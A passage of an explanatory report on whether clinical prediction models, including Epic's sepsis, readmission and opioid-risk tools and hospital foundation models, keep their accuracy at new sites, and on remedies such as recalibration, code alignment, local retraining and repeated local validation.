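Sepsis is unusually hard to define, so sepsis models may make deployed models in general look worse than they are. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's tools, published up to August 2025. The table shows the five tools with more than one study. Its last column gives the lowest and highest results, some of which come from different groups of patients at the same institution.

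| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average in outside studies | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration model, which predicts events such as a transfer to intensive care or death, did almost as well at other hospitals as Epic reported. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.89 in a study at the Mayo Clinic, compared with 0.90 in Epic's own tests. Evidently, a model trained on a few hospitals can still work at others.

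The deterioration model performs well on average, but its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single study at Yale New Haven. Patel and colleagues estimate that, for each of the five tools, at least 93% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies or sites rather than chance. These percentages are high partly because large samples reduce chance variation, so the ranges are a better guide to how much the differences matter.

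Some of the lowest results come from studies of unusual patient groups. The readmission model's AUROC was 0.51 among 467 people receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, but between 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals near Duke University. Two of the three outside studies of the mortality model covered only cancer patients, who may be harder to rank by risk because so many are seriously ill. In the third, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82. That is 0.07 below Epic's 0.89, about half the gap between Epic's figure and the average.

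A threshold's performance also depends on which patients the model is used on, so a cancer clinic and a general practice that adopted the same threshold would get very different results. At a threshold of 45, the mortality model identified 63% of deaths among patients whose cancer had spread, and 38% of the patients it flagged died. Among the people aged 65 or over, the same threshold identified only 23% of deaths, and 22% of those flagged died.

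Patel and colleagues note that studies with poor results may be less likely to be published, which would make the averages too high. They also left out studies that didn't report an AUROC, and most of the remaining studies lacked calibration figures. The review therefore shows much more about how well these models rank patients than about whether a hospital can trust a predicted risk.

### A good AUROC with few cases caught

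Epic's opioid risk score shows that ranking patients well may guarantee little else about a model's performance. In *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (2026), Hooker, Rossom and colleagues followed 704,764 adults who had visited a primary care clinic and had no diagnosis of opioid use disorder. They counted how many received that diagnosis or had an overdose in the next 12 months.

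The C-statistic was 0.815, higher than the average for any of the five tools in the table. But the model classed 99.6% of patients as low risk and flagged only 185 of the 2,362 who went on to have a diagnosis or overdose, a sensitivity of 7.8%. Of the patients it flagged, 6.9% had one of these outcomes.

These figures are compatible because the outcome was so rare. Only 0.3% of patients had a diagnosis or overdose. The small group the model flagged had about 20 times that risk, but nearly all the cases occurred among the hundreds of thousands of people it didn't flag. A lower threshold would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. At the threshold Hooker and colleagues tested, the model would be little help to a clinic that wanted to offer treatment to most people at risk.

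Hooker and colleagues also found the model poorly calibrated, with predictions that were too low for patients who had one of the outcomes. Those low predictions don't prove poor calibration by themselves, since even a perfectly calibrated model gives low risks to most people who later have a rare event. The study shows that a model can miss most cases across a large population, but its main results combine the three health systems, so they don't show whether the model worked better in one system than in another.

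### Familiar and unfamiliar places

The Epic studies cover one company's products, mostly in the United States. Chen, Li and Lin reviewed 171 studies of medical AI models that regulators had approved or clinicians were using, in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models in real-world clinical applications* (2026). These studies compared the models' accuracy with clinicians' accuracy in areas such as sepsis diagnosis and cancer detection.

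According to the newsletter writer Evans's summary of the results, when models were evaluated in the same country or city where they were developed, they were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' accuracy was therefore 8.8 percentage points lower in unfamiliar places, while the clinicians' was only one point lower.

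The clinicians' steady results suggest that the cases in unfamiliar places weren't simply much harder. But the review compared different groups of studies, which may have covered different diseases and kinds of model, rather than following the same models from familiar to unfamiliar places. The 8.8 points therefore don't measure what any one model loses when it moves. The figures also can't be plain averages of two groups that make up the whole set, because clinicians' overall accuracy (77.8%) was higher than their accuracy in either group.

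"Familiar" is also a loose term here. A model developed at one Boston hospital would count as on familiar ground in any American hospital, including those where Epic's first sepsis model did little better than guessing. The review therefore gives some evidence that moving a model to another country or city matters, but it could easily miss differences between hospitals within one country.

Chen, Li and Lin also conclude that the models lose their advantage over clinicians among disadvantaged groups, including minority communities and people in lower-middle-income countries. This lends some support to broader training data. However, patients in poorer countries usually differ from the training patients in their hospitals, equipment and illnesses as well as their demographics, and the comparison can't separate these influences. None of the 171 studies took place in a low-income country, so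 the review has no evidence about the places where care is likely to differ most from that in the training hospitals.

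## What has been shown to improve performance at a new site

The number of contributing organisations is a better argument for a dataset such as Cosmos than its match to the census, and researchers have tested it more directly. Cosmos draws on more than 330 health organisations, and a model trained on data from hundreds of hospitals may perform better at a new one, whatever the race, age and sex of its patients.

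Training data can come from a wide variety of patients without coming from a wide variety of sites, and the reverse is also true. One large hospital in a diverse city can supply patients of every age and ethnic group, with one laboratory testing all of them and one team coding all their records. Fifty rural hospitals can differ in how they order tests and record diagnoses even if almost all their patients are White. If a drug code predicts kidney injury at only one of those fifty hospitals, it will have little influence on a model trained on all of them, but a model trained at that hospital alone may depend on it. Cosmos has many sites, but they all use Epic's software, so they probably differ less in how they store records than in how they treat patients.

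### Training on several databases

The standard test is internal-external cross-validation, in which researchers train a model on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this for each site. They first convert every site's records to the same units and definitions, and they settle every detail of each model without using data from its test site. Careful researchers also train a local model on some of the test site's patients and compare both models on the rest, which shows how much performance there could still improve.

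Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, did this with four intensive care databases. Three each came from one hospital, in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Boston, and the fourth, eICU, covers about 200 American hospitals. The table gives the AUROCs for one type of neural network that predicted sepsis within six hours.

| Tested on | Trained on one other database (range) | Trained on the other three | Trained locally | Trained on all four |
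|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.697–0.723 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| Switzerland | 0.672–0.722 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| eICU | 0.597–0.697 | 0.711 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Boston | 0.657–0.764 | 0.787 | 0.816 | 0.831 |

For sepsis, a model trained on three combined databases outperformed the best single-database model at every test site, by 0.014 to 0.024, but never matched a model trained on local data. For acute kidney injury, the combined model did worse than the best single-database model at all four sites. A hospital can't know in advance which single database would suit it best, so combining them is still useful because it avoids the worst choice. The largest loss was 0.21, when a kidney injury model trained on Dutch data was tested on eICU.

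The two American databases also allow an approximate test of demographic matching. The median age was 65 in both. Among patients with a recorded race, 78% were White and 11% Black in eICU, compared with 76% and 12% in Boston. Women made up 46% of patients in eICU and 44% in Boston. Yet models trained on one database and tested on the other had AUROCs 0.02 to 0.05 lower than local models for death, kidney injury and sepsis. A lack of training data can't explain the losses in Boston, because the eICU models were trained on more patients than the local ones.

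Having many hospitals in the training data did not help much with transfer to Europe. The model trained on Boston data did better than the one trained on the multi-hospital eICU data in five of six comparisons at the Dutch and Swiss hospitals, though sometimes by a negligible margin. Differences in data quality may have contributed, since eICU lacked reliable records of the cultures that help identify sepsis.

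Results within the United States are more encouraging. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) trained one model on many eICU hospitals and found that it performed well at others, even compared with a model retrained on each hospital's own data. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with so many hospitals in the pool, almost every new hospital resembles at least one already included. If so, the benefit depends on whether the pool includes hospitals like the new one, which can't be determined from the number of contributing organisations.

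Adding more outside data also has diminishing returns. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which quadrupling the outside data improved predictions about as much as doubling the local data. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in outside data would help about as much as a tenfold increase in local data.

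Their own study used nine databases with 400,000 patients, and measured the value of outside data by the number of local patients needed to train an equally good model. For five databases, that number was roughly 1,500 to 15,000, depending on the database and the prediction. At a Chinese children's hospital, it was only about 100 for predicting two blood test results. The outside model was trained almost entirely on adults, so this gives some support to the demographic argument, at least for age. But the hospital was also in a different country, and its records differed in how often they included blood pressure.

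### Methods that try to build in transportability

Some training methods reward a model for relying on patterns that hold at several sites. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested five such methods, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the combined data. One raised the AUROC for predicting kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 in Switzerland but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 in eICU.

Londschien and colleagues had more success with anchor regression, which penalises a model when its average error differs between the training databases. When predicting a measure of kidney function, anchor regression could reduce the squared error by about 1% at several new sites and 3% at the children's hospital. However, the best penalty strength varied between sites and was difficult to choose without local data.

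Ploddi and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on methods for improving performance at a new site and sorted the methods into two groups. One group, data-driven methods, combines varied datasets or reweights the training patients. Researchers have tried several of these methods on real health records, with partial success. Combining models from five American databases improved risk ranking in a database left out of training, but calibration there was still poor. Reweighting the training patients for sepsis models also improved ranking more consistently than calibration, and reweighting can't correct concept shift.

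Knowledge-driven methods start from a diagram of causes and remove or adjust for inputs whose meaning varies between sites. For example, a developer might exclude a hospital's watermark on an electrocardiogram, or separate the effect of a statin from local prescribing habits. These methods could in principle handle changes in clinical practice, but they work only if the diagram is right. There is also less evidence for them. Researchers tested one of the main methods on simulated data and bicycle-hire records. Ploddi and colleagues consider comparisons on real and simulated data the most important task for future research.

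Their review leaves out methods that adjust a finished model for a new site. The case for those rests on individual experiments.

### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. A common version fits two numbers, a and b, to the outcomes of local patients:

log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

The log-odds of a risk p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Changing a raises or lowers every prediction, which helps when a model predicts too many or too few cases overall. Changing b moves the predictions further apart or closer together, which helps when they are too moderate or too extreme.

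Recalibration can repair some concept shift. In the lactate example, the pooled model gave tested patients a risk of 9.4% and untested patients 0.9%, while the true risks at Hospital A were 30% and 1%. Setting a to 2.67 and b to 1.55 converts the model's estimates to the true risks. Doctors who treat everyone with a risk above 15% would then treat all 1,000 tested patients instead of none.

Recalibration works perfectly here only because the model has a single input. With more inputs, two patients can have the same score for different reasons, and recalibration gives them both the same new score. In the Boston psychiatric hospitals, anxiety was associated with a lower risk of readmission at one hospital and a slightly higher risk at another. A model moved from the first to the second would still rank anxious patients too low after recalibration, because the formula doesn't change the order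 of patients when b is positive.

Hospitals need local outcomes to recalibrate a model. Rockenschaub and colleagues recalibrated their models on data from the training databases, but the combined models still frequently overestimated risk at the new site. They conclude that a model often needs recalibrating at a new site even when it ranks patients as well as before. They did not test how well local recalibration works or how many patients it requires.

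### Aligning codes and definitions

When two hospitals record the same fact differently, staff can translate one hospital's records into the other's terms. They need to know how each hospital records its data, but they need little or no outcome data from the new site.

In *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery*, Guedalia, Lipschuetz and colleagues (2021) trained models at two Israeli hospitals, A and B, to predict during labour whether a woman would need an emergency caesarean, then tested each model at the other hospital. The model trained at A worked about as well at B, but the model trained at B had an AUROC of 0.77 at A, compared with 0.84 for A's own model.

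Guedalia and colleagues traced the loss to one measurement, how far the baby's head had descended, which clinicians estimate in centimetres. Staff at Hospital A used the whole scale from −3 to +3, while most readings at Hospital B lay between −2 and +2. When the researchers aligned the two hospitals' readings at each stage of cervical dilation, the AUROC rose to 0.82. This recovered about five sevenths of the loss without changing the mix of patients at either hospital.

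Before the alignment, a simpler model that used only information available at admission had transferred better than the more detailed one. Extra inputs can make a model worse at a new site if staff there record them differently.

Aligning thousands of codes by hand is impractical. *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability* reports that, for models detecting infections acquired in healthcare, 45% of the data elements in one health system's training records were absent from a second system's. Grouping related codes under standard headings reduced the drop in AUROC at the second system by 51% on average. This worked better than discarding every code the two systems did not share, and grouping diagnoses and drugs mattered more than grouping laboratory tests.

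A newer approach represents medical codes by their meaning. GRASP, a model from 2026, uses a language model to turn the written description of each diagnosis, procedure and drug into a list of numbers, so that codes with similar descriptions get similar numbers. A code that never appeared in training can still contribute to a prediction. Researchers trained GRASP on 391,921 people in UK Biobank and tested it, without further training, in Finland and at the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They compared it with a similar network that gave each code random numbers. GRASP did significantly better for 12 of 22 outcomes in Finland and 5 of 22 in New York, but it still needed recalibration in new populations.

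Representing codes by meaning helps when hospitals use different codes for the same thing, but not when a shared code means something different at each hospital, such as a diagnosis that one enters only after a scan and another enters on suspicion.

### Further training on local records

Further training changes the model itself, so it can correct the effect of a single input, such as anxiety. Londschien and colleagues' method for linear models shows how it combines old and new information. It chooses the weights β that minimise

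Σ(y − Xβ)² + α‖β − β_outside‖²

The first term is the error on local patients, where y is the outcome and X is the patient's data. The second term grows as the new weights move away from the outside model's weights. A large α keeps the new weights close to the outside model's, which have no effect when α is zero. A hospital with 50 local patients would want a large α, because outcomes from so few patients are too noisy to justify big changes.

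A hospital can adapt a foundation model in two ways. It can continue the general training on its own records, which does not require choosing an outcome to predict, and it can fit a small final model that estimates a patient's risk from the foundation model's summary of that patient. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested both, using a model trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. It applied the model to data from a Toronto children's hospital and from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, to predict eight outcomes, including death, readmission and abnormal blood tests.

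The Stanford model's average AUROC was 0.880 in Toronto and 0.828 in Boston when only its final step was trained locally. Conventional models trained entirely on local data averaged 0.855 and 0.807, but chance could explain those differences. After continued training on local records, the Stanford model reached 0.901 and 0.848, and its advantage over the conventional models was statistically significant. Its average calibration error was also lower, at about half a percentage point compared with 1.5 for the conventional models.

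Even the unmodified Stanford model was trained on local outcomes in its final step, so the experiment doesn't show that a hospital could use it without local training. Guo and colleagues found that 128 labelled patients were enough for the further-trained model to match a conventional one trained on all the data. But they used a larger set of labelled patients to choose the settings, so a hospital would need more than 128 in practice.

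A foundation model trained on the Boston data transferred to Toronto significantly less well than the Stanford model did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to Stanford's larger and more diverse population. Stanford's data also included a children's hospital, which probably helped because the Toronto patients had a median age of seven. Coding remained an obstacle because many Toronto codes were missing from the Stanford model's vocabulary. As a result, it processed 51% fewer coded events there than the hospital's own foundation model did.

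A transfer from Boston to Chicago had more mixed results. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on MIMIC-IV and tested it at the University of Chicago Medical Center before and after further training on about 7,000 Chicago hospital stays (*Foundation models for electronic health records*). The figures are AUROCs.

| Outcome | Boston | Chicago, before local training | Chicago, after local training |
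|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later admission to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later need for a ventilator | 0.867 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

About 17% of the Boston test patients were Black, compared with 65% in Chicago, yet the model predicted death equally well in both cities. It failed when predicting admission to intensive care, which depends partly on each hospital's policies and free beds. The Chicago records also had about four times as many entries for the first 24 hours of a stay as the Boston records.

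Local training recovered most of the lost performance for intensive care and ventilation but made the other two predictions slightly worse. The local training patients first came to the hospital between 1 March and 5 April 2020, at the start of the covid-19 pandemic, while the test patients arrived from May 2020 onwards. Training on those unusual weeks may have fitted the model to patterns that did not last.

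### A new local model

A hospital with enough patients can train its own model from the start, which avoids the transfer problem. Londschien and colleagues found that outside data stopped helping at most of their main databases once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. This threshold may rise as outside models improve. An announcement from MedUni Wien (2026) describes ICareFM, an intensive care foundation model developed with data from 16 sources. After adaptation to a German hospital, it outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays there.

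A model from another site that is retrained on local data can perform worse than one built locally. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* (Luo, 2022) describes models for three American health systems. The models used about 140 inputs on average, and researchers made a simpler version of each with the 20 or so most important. When they retrained one system's simpler version on another system's data, it performed up to 4.1% worse than the model built for the second system, because the most important inputs differed between the two systems.

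Small hospitals rarely have enough patients to build a good model. Guedalia and colleagues simulated a small hospital by training caesarean prediction models on samples of births from Hospital B. The AUROC was 0.80 with 5,000 births and 0.83 with 25,000, while Hospital A's model reached 0.86 at Hospital B. A real small hospital might differ more from Hospital A than Hospital B did, so the outside model's advantage could be smaller there.

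### Repeated local validation

Even with these remedies, a model still needs to be checked at each hospital. The performance of Epic's second sepsis model still varied between health systems after each had tuned it, and further training in Chicago made two of four predictions worse. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for site-specific validation, in which each site tests a model before using it and keeps checking it afterwards.

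*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sets out three stages for introducing a model at a hospital. The hospital first tests the model on its past records, including those of recent patients. It then runs the model silently on live data, without showing clinicians the scores. Clinicians start using the model only after both tests, and the hospital then studies whether care improves. The silent stage matters because tests on stored records can miss faults in the live data feed, and because clinicians can't yet change the outcomes by responding to alerts.

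During the first two stages, the hospital would check that every input arrives on time, in the right units and under the expected codes. It would compare predicted with observed cases, overall and at different levels of risk, and calculate the AUROC from scores produced before clinicians had acted on their own suspicions. At its planned threshold, it would count the cases caught, the false alerts per true alert and the hours of warning. It would also break down these results by race, age and sex where there were enough patients.

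The site would have to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, and also after any change in laboratory equipment, coding or treatment. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool can be considered "fully validated", because populations and care keep changing.

Small hospitals may lack the patients and staff for all this, and having few cases limits what they can learn. Even if a model is right on average, the ratio of observed to predicted cases will vary by chance. In 95% of samples, it will fall roughly between exp(−1.96/√n) and exp(1.96/√n), where n is the number of cases. The table applies this formula to an outcome that affects 4% of patients.

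| Cases | Patients needed | Range due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 625 | 0.68–1.48 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.82–1.22 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.91–1.10 |

A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would need 15 months of records to collect 100 cases. That many cases is enough to detect a model that predicts twice as many cases as occur, but not one that is wrong by 10%. Since the first stage uses past records, the hospital doesn't have to wait 15 months. It would still learn little about small groups, because a group that makes up 3% of patients would contribute about three of the 100 cases. For those groups, it would have to rely on results pooled from many hospitals.

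Some remedies also need more computing power than others. Recalibration fits two numbers and runs on an ordinary computer, whereas Guo and colleagues used up to four specialised processors for their foundation models and warn that some institutions lack the resources for continued training. Both approaches need skilled staff to convert local records to a common format. Neighbouring hospitals could share an analyst, and a vendor could supply software to compare predictions with outcomes.

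Hospitals that could gain the most from an outside model often have the fewest patients to check it on. A hospital that can't collect even 25 cases has to judge the model by how it performed at other hospitals. Vendors could publish those results separately for each hospital, so that a small rural hospital could look up the results from similar ones.
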